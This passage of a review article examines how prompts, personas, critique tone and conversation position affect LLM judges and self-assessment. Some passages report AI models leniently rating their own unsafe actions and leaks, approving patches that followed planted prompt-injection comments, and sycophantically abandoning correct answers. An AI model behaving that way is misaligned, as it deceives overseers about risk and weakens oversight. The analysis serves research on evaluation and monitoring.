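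Stating that errors existed had a much weaker effect. It reliably increased the count only for GPT-5.4 and Haiku 4.5, by about 0.6 errors each. This condition is the closest to an ordinary fault-finding instruction, so the result is mildly reassuring. But every passage contained at least three errors, so the statement was always true. The experiment therefore can't show how often a model would invent an error in correct text when told it contains one.

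### A skeptical evaluator that revises answers

*Trustworthy AI Through Dual-Role Reasoning*, by Li-Chen, Lobo-Santos and colleagues, is the most direct test of a critical role inside a single response. Six models each wrote a tentative answer as a helpful assistant, then examined it as an evaluator and gave a final answer. The evaluator had four versions: legal, ethical, psychological and a plain one with no special theory. The psychological evaluator, which was told to look for cognitive biases and overconfidence, was the most skeptical.

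The abstract reports that the same skepticism raised accuracy by 6.12% on truthfulness and lowered it by 6.10% on bias detection. These figures are percentage points, and both come from one model, Gemma 3 27B, with the psychological evaluator. Averaged over all six models, that evaluator raised accuracy by 3.3 points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and lowered it by 1.5 points on BBQ, a test of social stereotyping. Three of the models improved slightly on BBQ.

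These scores compare tentative answers with revised ones, so they mix assessment with repair. The number of answers that Gemma improved and spoiled gives a clearer picture:

| Test | Tentative accuracy | Wrong answers made right | Right answers made wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 67.1% | 75 of about 269 (28%) | 25 of about 548 (5%) | 73.2% |
| BBQ | 90.0% | 59 of about 110 (54%) | 126 of about 990 (13%) | 83.9% |

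Gemma corrected a larger share of its mistakes on BBQ than on TruthfulQA, but its accuracy on BBQ fell because nine in ten of its answers were already right, so it had far more correct answers to get wrong than mistakes to correct. If it had started at 67% accuracy and revised at the same rates, its accuracy would have risen by about nine points. Li-Chen and colleagues attribute the opposite results to the type of task, but the gap in starting accuracy could explain much of the difference.

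The type of task probably also matters, since Gemma changed correct answers to wrong ones more than twice as often on BBQ. In 122 of the 126 cases, it switched to "cannot be determined". One BBQ question describes two neighbours, an unemployed person with low vision and a person with glasses who is an engineer at a large technology company, and asks which of them works as a developer. The tentative answer was the person with glasses. The evaluator objected that an engineer isn't necessarily a developer and changed the answer to "cannot be determined", which BBQ counts as wrong. The objection has some merit, but answering the question doesn't require that much certainty.

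The models were also told from the start that an evaluator would follow, which may have changed their first drafts. In a separate test with harmful requests, DeepSeek-V3 complied in 73% of its tentative answers when an ethical evaluator was due to review them and in 32% when a plain evaluator was. In its final answers, it complied 9% of the time with the ethical evaluator and 26% with the plain one. The ethical evaluator led to safer final answers, but some of the apparent improvement came from starting with worse drafts.

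### When are extra false alarms worth accepting?

Like Chen and colleagues in the restaurant study, the researchers behind *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* point out that the best prompt depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Compared with a lenient prompt, a strict one is worth using if

cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm > (share of correct answers × rise in false-alarm rate) ÷ (share of wrong answers × rise in hit rate)

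Suppose GPT-4o reviews 1,000 functions, 900 correct and 100 faulty, and makes errors at the same rates as on MBPP. A developer needs 10 minutes to dismiss a false alarm and 20 hours to find and fix a missed fault later. The last row uses the third prompt followed by the filter, a combination that gave GPT-4o a false alarm rate of 40.0% and a miss rate of 0.4%.

| Review | Missed faults | False alarms | Cost of misses | Cost of false alarms | Total |
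|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 3.7 | 323 | 74 hours | 54 hours | 128 hours |
| With explanation | 0 | 667 | 0 hours | 111 hours | 111 hours |
| With explanation, fix and filter | 0.4 | 360 | 8 hours | 60 hours | 68 hours |

Given these times, asking for an explanation saves 17 hours, even though it more than doubles the false alarms. If a missed fault took only 10 hours to repair, the verdict-only prompt would take less time, 91 hours compared with 111. The two prompts break even when a missed fault takes 15.5 hours, about 93 times as long as a false alarm. This break-even ratio would fall to about 10 if half the functions were faulty and rise to about 1,000 if 1% were.

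The saving is also less certain than it appears in the table. With the explanation prompt, GPT-4o missed none of 513 faulty programs, but its true miss rate could still be about 0.6%, which would reduce the saving from 17 hours to about 5.

The calculation assumes that the developer investigates every complaint properly. With the verdict-only prompt, 23% of the functions that GPT-4o flags are faulty. With the explanation prompt, GPT-4o flags 767 of the 1,000 functions, and only 13% of those are faulty. A developer who finds that seven in eight complaints are groundless may start to dismiss them without looking, and would then miss the extra faults that the explanation prompt catches.

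## Do strict personas and harsh tone make a judge more accurate?

Unlike the longer code-review prompts, which changed what the reviewer had to write, a strict persona changes only the judge's manner. In Zhang's safety test, an expert persona made the judge slightly more lenient than no persona did, but there were no human labels to show which verdicts were better. Other experiments had a standard to check the verdicts against.

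### Strict and lenient personas

In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had two models, Qwen2.5-32B and LLaMA-3.1-8B, answer questions from eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general reasoning. A judge then saw each question, the correct answer and a model's full solution, and decided whether the solution was correct.

The team tested five small open-weight judges with six personas: strict, lenient, Industry, Logic, Safety and Helpful. Under the lenient persona, judges were to forgive errors and award partial credit. Judges gave their verdict either immediately, in at most ten tokens (words or parts of words), or after up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that matched the answer key. Each figure is based on 64,824 verdicts.

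| Judge | Verdict | No persona | Strict | Lenient | Industry | Logic | Safety | Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Quick | 86.8 | 86.7 | 76.6 | 86.3 | 87.1 | 85.4 | 86.2 |
| | Reasoned | 83.7 | 78.3 | 81.3 | 84.5 | 82.5 | 81.6 | 82.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Quick | 87.6 | 89.0 | 89.7 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 89.4 | 88.9 |
| | Reasoned | 87.8 | 87.7 | 87.8 | 88.0 | 87.9 | 87.9 | 87.8 |
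| Qwen3-14B | Quick | 89.5 | 89.4 | 89.4 | 89.3 | 89.4 | 89.3 | 89.4 |
| | Reasoned | 87.9 | 87.8 | 88.0 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 88.2 |
| Phi-4 | Quick | 89.6 | 89.8 | 89.3 | 89.6 | 89.9 | 89.8 | 89.6 |
| | Reasoned | 87.2 | 87.3 | 85.9 | 87.1 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.1 |
| Phi-4-mini | Quick | 88.2 | 86.9 | 86.9 | 86.8 | 87.5 | 87.8 | 86.7 |
| | Reasoned | 87.6 | 75.7 | 86.5 | 85.1 | 86.5 | 83.6 | 87.4 |

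The strict persona raised accuracy in only three of the ten rows. Its largest gain was 1.5 points, for Qwen3-4B's quick verdicts, but the lenient persona raised the same judge's accuracy by 2.2 points. Since all six personas helped that judge, strictness probably didn't cause the gain. Averaged over the ten rows, the strict persona lowered accuracy by 1.7 points and the lenient one by 1.4. The changes for the other four ranged from −4.0 to +2.2 points.

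The two largest drops in accuracy came from opposite instructions. LLaMA lost 10.2 points on quick verdicts with the lenient persona, and Phi-4-mini lost 11.9 points on reasoned verdicts with the strict one. Laddha and colleagues think that LLaMA accepted more wrong answers that looked like reasonable attempts, and that Phi-4-mini rejected more correct ones. Both explanations are plausible, but the persona results include only overall accuracy, so they don't show which kind of error increased.

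The scoring could also explain part of Phi-4-mini's loss. The answer key is based only on the final answer, and the quick prompt told judges to consider only that too. A strict judge with room to reason might reject a solution that reaches the right answer because it contains a flawed step, and be marked wrong. Laddha and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning gives a persona more opportunity to influence the judge. With reasoning, the gap between the best and worst persona widened for three judges but narrowed for LLaMA and Qwen3-4B.

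Only LLaMA judged its own answers, which were half of the answers it saw. The persona results combine both halves, so they don't show whether the lenient persona made LLaMA grade its own answers more generously than the others. The answer key also limits what the experiment can show about self-assessment. A judge with the correct answer mainly needs to compare two answers, whereas a model checking its own work has to work out whether its answer is right. A persona could improve or reduce accuracy more on that harder task.

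### The same accuracy with different errors

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) did separate the two kinds of error. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and ten newer models judged its answers after being given the correct ones. Combining the ten judges with three prompts and two reasoning-effort settings produced 60 designs. Their average accuracy was 96.5%, and the worst design reached 92.7%.

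The researchers define leniency as the share of a judge's errors that consist of accepting a wrong answer:

leniency = wrong answers accepted ÷ (wrong answers accepted + correct answers rejected)

This rate fell from 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the longest. Accuracy barely changed because it counts both kinds of error equally, so an increase in one kind can offset a decrease in the other. Multiplying the published error totals by the leniency rates gives the number of errors of each kind. Each row covers 12,000 verdicts.

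| Prompt | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 96.6% | 330 | 76 | 81.3% |
| Middle | 96.8% | 283 | 103 | 73.3% |
| Longest | 96.0% | 249 | 226 | 52.4% |

The longest prompt prevented 81 wrong acceptances but added 150 wrong rejections. If half of the 600 answers were correct, the pooled d′ would fall from about 3.8 to 3.5 and *c* from 0.32 to 0.02. The judges became much stricter and, judged by these labels, slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

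However, the labels may be biased against the longest prompt. Besides 14 worked examples, that prompt had stricter rules, which required a judge to check the reasoning as well as the final answer and to mark the whole response incorrect for one critical error. For most questions, the "true" label was the verdict shared by at least 90% of the 60 designs, and 40 of those designs used prompts without these rules.

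Of the 150 extra rejections, 125 came from questions on which the designs agreed almost unanimously. In some of these, the judge could have been following stricter instructions that the majority hadn't received. The team settled the labels by hand for the 47 questions with more disagreement. On those questions, the longest prompt scored 66.3% and the shortest 61.8%, but the effect of prompt detail on accuracy wasn't statistically significant.

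The effect also depended on how lenient a judge was to begin with. These figures compare the shortest prompt with the longest for four of the ten judges, with 1,200 verdicts per prompt:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 74 → 61 | 2 → 2 | 93.7% → 94.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 31 → 18 | 7 → 18 | 96.8% → 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 19 → 22 | 4 → 54 | 98.1% → 93.7% |
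| GPT-5.6 Terra | 22 → 22 | 9 → 56 | 97.4% → 93.5% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash almost never rejected a correct answer, so it had room to become stricter, and the longest prompt made it more accurate. DeepSeek and GPT-5.6 Terra each rejected about 50 more correct answers without catching more wrong ones. Gemini's wrong acceptances fell by about a sixth, but its leniency rate only moved from 97.4% to 96.8%, so the improvement would be easy to miss from that rate alone.

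Lower reasoning effort had no significant effect on the judges' accuracy or leniency, but the reviewers in Shen and colleagues' patch reviews caught more bad code with more effort. A likely reason is that those reviewers had to search for the fault, while these judges had the correct answer.

None of the ten judges had written the answers. Gemini 3.7 Flash comes from the same developer as Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that its leniency might be related to self-preference. They had only one such judge and no answers from other developers' models, so they couldn't separate favouritism from general leniency. The same instructions helped one judge and harmed others, so for self-assessment, their results support measuring a judge's existing errors before telling it to be strict.

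### Stricter rules

Changing the rules also changes which verdicts are right. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested this with judges that read a record of an AI agent's actions and decided whether the agent had followed a safety policy. The strict and lenient versions covered the same risks, but the strict one used phrases such as "must not" and "any violation", while the lenient one used "should avoid" and "clear and significant violations".

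Five judges assessed 200 records each under both policies. Switching from strict to lenient changed these verdicts:

| Judge | Unsafe to safe | Safe to unsafe | Share of verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 141 | 0 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 122 | 1 | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 118 | 0 | 59.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 70 | 0 | 35.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64 | 0 | 32.0% |

Of the 516 changes, 515 went in the expected direction. The judges clearly respond to the strictness of a rule, but this doesn't show that they respond by the right amount. The records came from ASSEBench, a benchmark in which people labeled each case under a strict and a lenient standard. Those two labels differed for half the cases in the researchers' main ASSEBench sample. If the same were true of the 200 records, the human labels would have changed in about 100 cases, and three of the five judges changed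 more verdicts than that. This would resemble the overreaction that Laubrock found when he told models how common AI-written text was.

Softer words alone had much less effect. When Weng and colleagues changed only the force of the obligations, such as "must not" to "should avoid", the change in verdicts ranged from 2.5 points below to 6.1 points above the change from repeating the same prompt. The large shifts therefore probably came mostly from redefining what counted as a violation. Stating which faults justify rejection may do more to make a reviewer stricter than a sterner tone would.

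Some wording changes that should not have mattered affected the verdicts. Moving an exception from the middle of the policy to the front flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the usual variation between runs. Adding irrelevant details such as version numbers and review notes flipped between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe, perhaps because the details made the policy look more official.

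In tests by Weng and colleagues, switching policies changed at least 32% of verdicts, while the most disruptive rewrite that preserved the meaning changed about 10% beyond the usual variation between runs. These results contradict their conclusion that judges react to meaningful and meaningless changes with "comparable strength". For GPT-5.6-sol, the strongest judge, rewrites that preserved the meaning caused no changes beyond the usual variation.

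The agents' records came from existing benchmarks, not from the judges, so the experiment didn't test whether a model applies a strict rule to its own work as readily as to someone else's. It also can't show whether strict rules improve accuracy, because each policy has its own set of correct verdicts.

### Harsh critique of a model that can change its answer

In a self-correction loop, the critic's tone may affect the model that reads the critique and decides whether to keep its answer more than it affects the critic's own verdict. Chang and Geng (2026) tested this in *RAudit* with short stories that each contained a causal claim. A model decided whether the claim was valid, an auditor without access to the correct answer criticised its reasoning, and the model answered again. The critique's introduction was either polite and collaborative or stern and commanding, while its content stayed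 the same.

The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, all of them old by late 2026. Together they gave 1,130 initial answers, which received both kinds of critique:

| Tone | Correct answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Net gain | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 100 of 518 (19.3%) | 154 of 612 (25.2%) | 54 | 50.6% |
| Authoritative | 149 of 518 (28.8%) | 188 of 612 (30.7%) | 39 | 49.3% |

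The models started at 45.8% accuracy and improved under both tones. The harsher tone led them to correct 34 more wrong answers but abandon 49 more correct ones, leaving 15 fewer correct answers than the milder tone. McNemar's test would give a p-value of about 0.12 even if the two tones led to different outcomes on only those 83 answers, the case in which the evidence for a difference would be strongest.

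If each recorded change counts as flagging an answer as wrong, d′, which measures how well the models tell wrong answers from correct ones, falls from about 0.20 under the polite critique to about 0.06 under the authoritative one. Under the authoritative critique, the models were almost as likely to abandon a correct answer as to correct a wrong one. This calculation misses changes from one wrong answer to another, but the pattern fits a model that gives in more easily without becoming much better at recognising its mistakes.

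Nearly all of the net difference came from GPT-3.5, which abandoned correct answers 14.8 percentage points more often under the harsher tone without correcting more errors. Claude and Llama also abandoned correct answers more often, but they corrected more errors too, and the net result was slightly positive. The tone hardly affected GPT-4o.

Harshness had the opposite effect on mathematics problems in which the user suggested a wrong answer. Across six models and about 3,000 trials with each tone, the models abandoned 88 correct answers after polite critique and 32 after authoritative critique. They corrected a similar number of wrong answers after each (49 and 46). Chang and Geng think a firm critic helps a model resist a misleading user.

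But here the critiques seem to have differed in content too. In one problem, a house cost $350,000 plus fees of 5% and 12%, and Claude correctly calculated that this exceeded the $400,000 budget by $9,500. The user had suggested $11,403. The polite auditor asked whether that figure meant Claude had missed a setup fee, and Claude invented one to match it. In the examples of successful authoritative critique, the auditor pointed out contradictions between the model's working and its conclusion, which a polite auditor could also have done.

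The paper's mathematics results are also inconsistent. Its accuracy figures imply that authoritative critique raised the number of correct answers by about 124, while its counts of changed answers imply a gain of only 14. The authoritative tone did better in both sets of figures, but the size of its benefit is unclear.

### Replacing the judge

Chang and Geng also measured how much their conclusions depended on the judge. They classified each model by how often it abandoned correct answers and whether these outnumbered the wrong answers it corrected. Claude looked discerning when GPT-4o decided which answers were correct, but sycophantic (too ready to give way) when GPT-5.2 judged the same responses. The same change of judge moved GPT-3.5 from volatile to sycophantic and Gemini from discerning to cautious. Llama and GPT-4o kept their classifications.

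With GPT-4o as the judge, critique produced a net gain of 93 correct answers across the five models and both tones, but with GPT-5.2 as the judge, it produced a net loss of 32. This difference of 125 between judges is far larger than the difference of 15 between the two tones, which Chang and Geng report only for GPT-4o.

They conclude that the weaker judge had hidden the models' faults. GPT-5.2 may well be the better judge, but they don't report checking either judge's verdicts against human ones in this comparison. Switching to GPT-5.2 also lowered Llama's measured rate of abandoning correct answers from 23.4% to 12.7%, so GPT-5.2 wasn't simply harsher.

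GPT-4o was both the default auditor and one of the audited models, so this study includes some cases of a model assessing its own answers. In those cases, making the same critique harsher made almost no difference. GPT-4o abandoned correct answers 0.8 points less often and corrected wrong ones 1.0 point less often. This result comes from one old model, which is too little to generalise from.

### A harsh judge without an answer key

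Overton's *LLM-as-a-Judge* describes a small experiment at the University of Idaho. He sampled 400 observations from a project on sentiment analysis, where models label a text positive, neutral or negative. GPT-OSS 120B rated explanations written by four models, including itself, on nine criteria such as fluency and coherence. The prompt already asked for "very critical" evaluations, but most scores were close to the top of the five-point scale, so he added three lines telling the judge to be harsh but fair.

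Average scores fell or stayed the same on every criterion, and the ratings became more spread out. Overton considers this an improvement because the judge drew more distinctions between the explanations. That would be useful if the distinctions were real, but there was no answer key to check them against.

Under the harsh prompt, GPT-OSS's average coherence score for its own explanations fell from 4.86 to 3.63, while its scores for the other three models' explanations fell by 0.39 to 0.53 points. Overton describes the judge as much harsher on itself, but the difference came almost entirely from coherence. On the other eight criteria, its own explanations lost an average of 0.13 points and the other models' lost 0.12 to 0.13. The prompt called every explanation "user generated", so it didn't tell the judge which ones were its own. The drop could come from a feature of GPT-OSS's writing style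 that the judge penalised when prompted to be harsh. Having a second judge rate the same explanations would help to test that.

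## Why are models lenient when they check inside the same conversation?

Overton's prompt didn't identify which explanations the judge had written. When a model checks its answer inside the same conversation, the answer is in an assistant turn, which often identifies it as the model's own. Khullar and colleagues found that this position makes models more lenient, even when the request to assess the answer is neutral.

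### The same work in three places

The researchers tested ten models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They compared ratings in the three placements introduced earlier: a new context, a later turn and the same turn.

The clearest numbers come from code correctness. The models wrote patches for issues from SWE-bench, an older benchmark of real software problems, and a patch counted as correct if it passed the benchmark's tests. The researchers chose issues that a weaker model had failed to solve, so there would be plausible mistakes to catch.

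| Where the rating took place | AUROC | Pairs ranked wrongly, out of 100 | Equivalent d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| New context | 0.99 | 1 | 3.3 |
| Later turn | 0.92 | 8 | 2.0 |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 11 | 1.7 |

According to Khullar and colleagues, AUROC fell because the models inflated their ratings of wrong patches more than their ratings of correct ones.

To test security, the team planted comments in the code that told models to do something unsafe, such as installing an untrustworthy dependency. They kept only the patches in which the model had obeyed. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve such a patch in the conversation where they wrote it as in a new context. Every patch in this test was unsafe, so the result shows that models missed more faults in the same conversation, but not whether they also judged safe patches differently.

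In a simulation where models could leak confidential documents by email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a real leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new context but 0 in its own conversation. Extreme shifts in the opposite direction also occurred, but they were five to ten times less common.

An earlier version of the study, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* (2025), reports how models that operate a computer rated risk in 65 high-risk scenarios, such as a phishing email with a link to click. The average rating was 82 out of 100 when the model rated the action in a new context. When the model appeared to have just taken the action itself, the average was 20.4 points lower if it gave the rating in a later turn and 15.6 points lower if it gave the rating in the same turn.

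The computer-use results have two weaknesses. The new-context request concerns an action the model might take, while the inline request concerns one it has apparently already taken. A model could reasonably see less risk in a click that has had no visible consequences. Khullar and colleagues also excluded cases in which a model refused to accept that it had taken the harmful action. Those may have been some of the most critical responses, so excluding them could exaggerate the leniency.

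The results for written answers to ethical dilemmas are hard to interpret. According to the text, shifts in the model's favour outnumbered shifts against it, but a table lists seven of the ten models as self-critical on average. The table's signs may be reversed, because a fall in a harmfulness score means more leniency.

### What made no difference

Naming the author changed scores by no more than about half a point out of ten for most models. But the team tested authorship labels and phrases such as "judge this fairly" only in a new conversation, where there was little leniency to remove. The results therefore don't show whether an appeal to fairness would help a model checking its answer in the same conversation.

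More reasoning didn't consistently reduce the bias either. Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before it rated harmful code, and found no clear trend. The bias sometimes weakened after long reasoning, and they suggest this is because a long stretch of new text makes the earlier answer seem less like the model's own.

Whether the model had actually written the patch made a large difference. The team had models rate one another's patches and compared each rating with the same model's rating of the same patch in a new context. Ratings rose most when a model judged its own patch in its own turn. Moving another model's patch into that turn usually had much less effect. If the new-context prompt were simply harsher, the two effects should have been similar.

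A developer who tests an inline checker on a fixed set of other people's code could therefore miss much of the problem. Checking inline is tempting partly because it costs less, since a follow-up question can reuse computation from the conversation so far.

### A change of rater

The figure that shows larger inflation for wrong patches compares GPT-5's ratings of its own code with Claude Sonnet 4's ratings of the same code. This comparison is confounded because the raters are different models. GPT-5 might give wrong patches higher ratings because it is a worse or more lenient reviewer of any code, rather than because it wrote them.

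This problem may also affect the AUROCs. Khullar and colleagues first describe the 0.99 as the result for models rating their own patches in a new context. Later they attribute it to Claude Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's patches, in both the same turn and a later one, and compare it with the 0.89 and 0.92. If the 0.99 came only from Claude, part of the drop could be due to a difference between Claude and GPT-5. The second description also conflicts with the methods section, where they write that they don't present same-turn results for other models' work.

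The evidence for the leniency itself is stronger because the grid of models rating one another's patches keeps the rater and the patch fixed. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Khullar and colleagues add that models showed minimal leniency towards their own patches in a new context. But the grid shows average ratings, which can't be used to tell whether the models became worse at ranking right patches above wrong ones.

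*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* argues that a model may prefer its own wrong answer because it can't solve the question, in which case it might prefer another model's wrong answer just as often. After comparing those two rates, the researchers found that only 51% of the examples in earlier findings of self-preference remained statistically significant. This objection applies to a comparison of GPT-5 with Claude on GPT-5's mistakes, but not to a comparison of one model's ratings of the same patch in two positions, because the model's ability to solve the problem is the same in both.

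The 0.99 is also surprisingly high, given that the best AUROC in the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues was 0.64 for a model reviewing its own finished patches in a new context. The tasks differed, and the wrong patches in the SWE-bench test may have been much easier to spot. But a commenter on the LessWrong post noticed that average correctness scores hardly differed between models, and that nearly every rater scored GPT-5's code below the much smaller GPT-5-nano's. This casts some doubt on how well the ratings measure correctness.

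### Errors in the model's own text

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) put identical errors in either the user's message or the model's own reply, moving only the marker that shows who is speaking. In the first condition, the user's message contained a question and a wrong answer, such as "1 + 1" and "3", and the model replied. In the second, the model's own reply began with the wrong answer, and the model could continue from there.

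The tests contained 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems with errors that GPT-4.1 had planted in the working, and 448 harder problems with mistakes that language models had made naturally. The score compares how often a model reached the right answer in each condition:

blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's own text ÷ share corrected in the user's text)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its correction rate when the same errors appear in its own text instead of the user's. For example, a model that corrects 80% of errors in the user's text and 28.4% in its own has a blind spot of 64.5%, which was the average across 14 open models that weren't trained to reason at length. Among closed models, Claude 3.5 Haiku's blind spot was 52.5% and Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%. All of these models are old by late 2026.

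Nobody asked the models to check anything in either condition. A user's wrong statement calls for a reply, but a model that appears to have just given its answer can stop there. The blind spot therefore measures how often a model starts to correct itself without being asked. Asking explicitly for a verdict, as an inline check does, might remove much of the gap.

Tsui found that adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. "But" and "However" helped less. With reasoning off, Qwen3-32B corrected 4.5% of the errors in its own text, but 79.3% when "Wait" was added. With reasoning on, it corrected 89.4%.

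"Wait" works somewhat like a one-word fault-finding prompt, since writers usually put it in this position when they have noticed a problem. But every answer in the benchmark contained an error, so the experiment can't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

The planted errors also overstate the problem for mistakes that models make naturally. Tsui collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, then presented them as the user's text. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Some of those corrections could be lucky second attempts, as in the revision experiments by Tao and colleagues. The models may have been unable to correct the rest, whether the errors appeared in their own text or the user's. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* proposes the related idea that stronger models make deeper errors that are harder to correct.

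### Missing examples of correction

Tsui blames the blind spot on training data. Developers often teach a model to answer questions by fine-tuning it on polished responses that don't show anyone making a mistake and then catching it. In several popular datasets of this kind, the median response contained no words such as "Wait" or "Hmm". In two datasets written by reasoning models, the median response contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other.

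To test this explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections. Its average blind spot fell by 76.0%:

| Test | Blind spot before | Blind spot after |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 82.9% | 8.8% |
| School mathematics | 97.1% | 34.7% |
| Harder mathematics | 88.9% | 21.2% |

More than 98% of the training examples came from subjects other than mathematics, so the model probably learned a general habit of correction rather than the mathematics it needed. The examples also taught it to reason step by step, which could explain part of the gain, but Tsui attributes a large share of it to the corrections. Models trained to reason had little or no blind spot.

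Tsui then compared the internal activations of two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, when the same error appeared in the model's own text and in the user's. Subtracting the average difference while a model processed errors in its own text made it correct more of them, but a random change of the same size mostly didn't.

"Wait" hardly moved the activations in that direction, so it seems to work in another way. Tsui calls this a direction for conversational role rather than authorship, because the experiment couldn't separate who was speaking from where in the conversation the text appeared.

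### An attempt at a formal explanation

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, try to derive the blind spot mathematically. As a model writes, it updates a list of numbers called its hidden state. For each step *t*, a matrix *J*ₜ describes how a small disturbance in the state carries over to the next step. Multiplying the matrices for all *T* steps gives the overall effect:

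*F* = *J*₁ × *J*₂ × … × *J*ₜ, up to *t* = *T*

The spectral radius of *F*, written ρ, is the size of its largest eigenvalue. Applying *F* repeatedly makes a disturbance die away if ρ is below 1, and makes some disturbances grow if ρ is above 1. Petrova and Vejsiu claim that a blind spot exists exactly when ρ is at least 1, because the model's error then persists and makes the wrong continuation look right.

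They also claim that a word such as "Wait" triggers correction exactly when its effect on the hidden state, κ, is large enough:

κ > (1 − ρ) ÷ (1 + ρ)

These two claims don't fit together. A blind spot requires ρ to be at least 1, which makes the threshold zero or negative (−0.09 when ρ = 1.2). Since κ lies between 0 and 1, any word that affects the state at all would exceed the threshold, so the formula can't explain why "Wait" works better than "However". The proof also shows that κ must stay below the threshold for the disturbance to shrink, but the theorem says that κ must exceed it.

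A deeper problem is that Petrova and Vejsiu's theory relies on a difference that was absent from Tsui's experiment, whose result it is meant to explain. They treat an external error as fixed text in the prompt and an internal one as a disturbance in the hidden state. Tsui inserted both errors as fixed text and changed only the speaker.

They report that their predictions match measured blind spots with a typical error of 3.2%. That match doesn't make the derivation valid, especially since the theorem gives only a yes-or-no condition, not a rate. Tsui's result also conflicts with their broader claim that reinforcement learning is necessary and fine-tuning isn't enough, but it doesn't contradict the theorem itself, which covers only fine-tuning on error-free examples.

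### Leniency after an earlier review

When a model checks an answer, the conversation may contain earlier reviews. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) tested whether those reviews affect the model's judgment. They had three open-weight models check step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. In some conversations, the model had already reviewed and repaired a solution to a different problem. The solution under review and the instructions were the same with or without that earlier review.

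The earlier review and repair reduced false alarms by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points compared with conversations that had an earlier exchange of similar length about something other than reviewing. The reduction appeared in all 15 combinations of three models and five wordings.

The next table gives the results for one wording, both with no earlier exchange and with an earlier review and repair in the model's own turns. The published rates are enough to calculate approximate values of d′ and *c*.

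| Model | Earlier review and repair | Hits | False alarms | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | No | 90.8% | 18.5% | 2.23 | −0.22 |
| | Yes | 90.5% | 15.7% | 2.32 | −0.15 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | No | 90.1% | 23.2% | 2.02 | −0.28 |
| | Yes | 88.5% | 19.7% | 2.05 | −0.17 |
| Ministral-3-14B | No | 96.9% | 69.1% | 1.37 | −1.18 |
| | Yes | 95.7% | 62.6% | 1.40 | −1.02 |

The criterion moved towards leniency in all 15 combinations, and the shift remained statistically significant in 13 after correction for multiple tests. No change in d′ remained significant after correction. Mazaheri and Mazaheri point out that their test was only half as sensitive to d′ as to *c*, so they could have missed a small improvement in discrimination.

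Leniency helped here because the models had been too harsh. Balanced accuracy rose in every combination, though significantly in only six. One of the researchers examined 50 of Ministral's false alarms and judged 82% simply wrong. In one, the model agreed that 5 trees × 6 lemons a year × 10 years made 300, then called the units inconsistent.

Turning on reasoning for the two Qwen models cut their false-alarm rate to about 6% even without an earlier review. Adding an earlier review still removed a similar proportion of the remaining false alarms, but it no longer improved balanced accuracy.

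The researchers tested five models and kept these three because their false-alarm rates responded to explicit changes of framing, so the three aren't a random sample. In Gemma-4-31B, one of the two excluded models, an earlier review and repair raised false alarms by 1.6 points.

Ministral became more lenient by a further 4.1 to 5.9 points, depending on the wording, when it had earlier reviewed and repaired a solution with a real error. If models simply continued in the tone of the conversation, finding an error should have made Ministral stricter. It may have judged the new solution against a clearly faulty one, though the experiment didn't test this. Neither Qwen model showed the same effect consistently.

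Unexpectedly, placing the earlier review in the model's own turns rather than the user's made little difference for the Qwen models and led to more false alarms for Ministral. This doesn't contradict the finding by Khullar and colleagues about a model's own answers, because the solution under review always came from the user.

### Training a model to grade itself

Training can also improve inline checking. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) trained models to end each response by predicting how an outside judge, GPT-5.4, would score it. (This is a different team from the Zhang who varied a safety judge's prompts.) The models predicted scores from 0 to 9 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

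Training alternated between two phases. The first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for good answers and accurate forecasts. The second replaced the model's forecasts with the judge's actual scores and trained the model on those scores but not on the answers. The cycle was repeated 15 times with only 160 different prompts.

They call their measure calibration, but it measures agreement with the judge, not with observed success rates:

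agreement = (1 − average gap between forecast and judge's score ÷ 9)²

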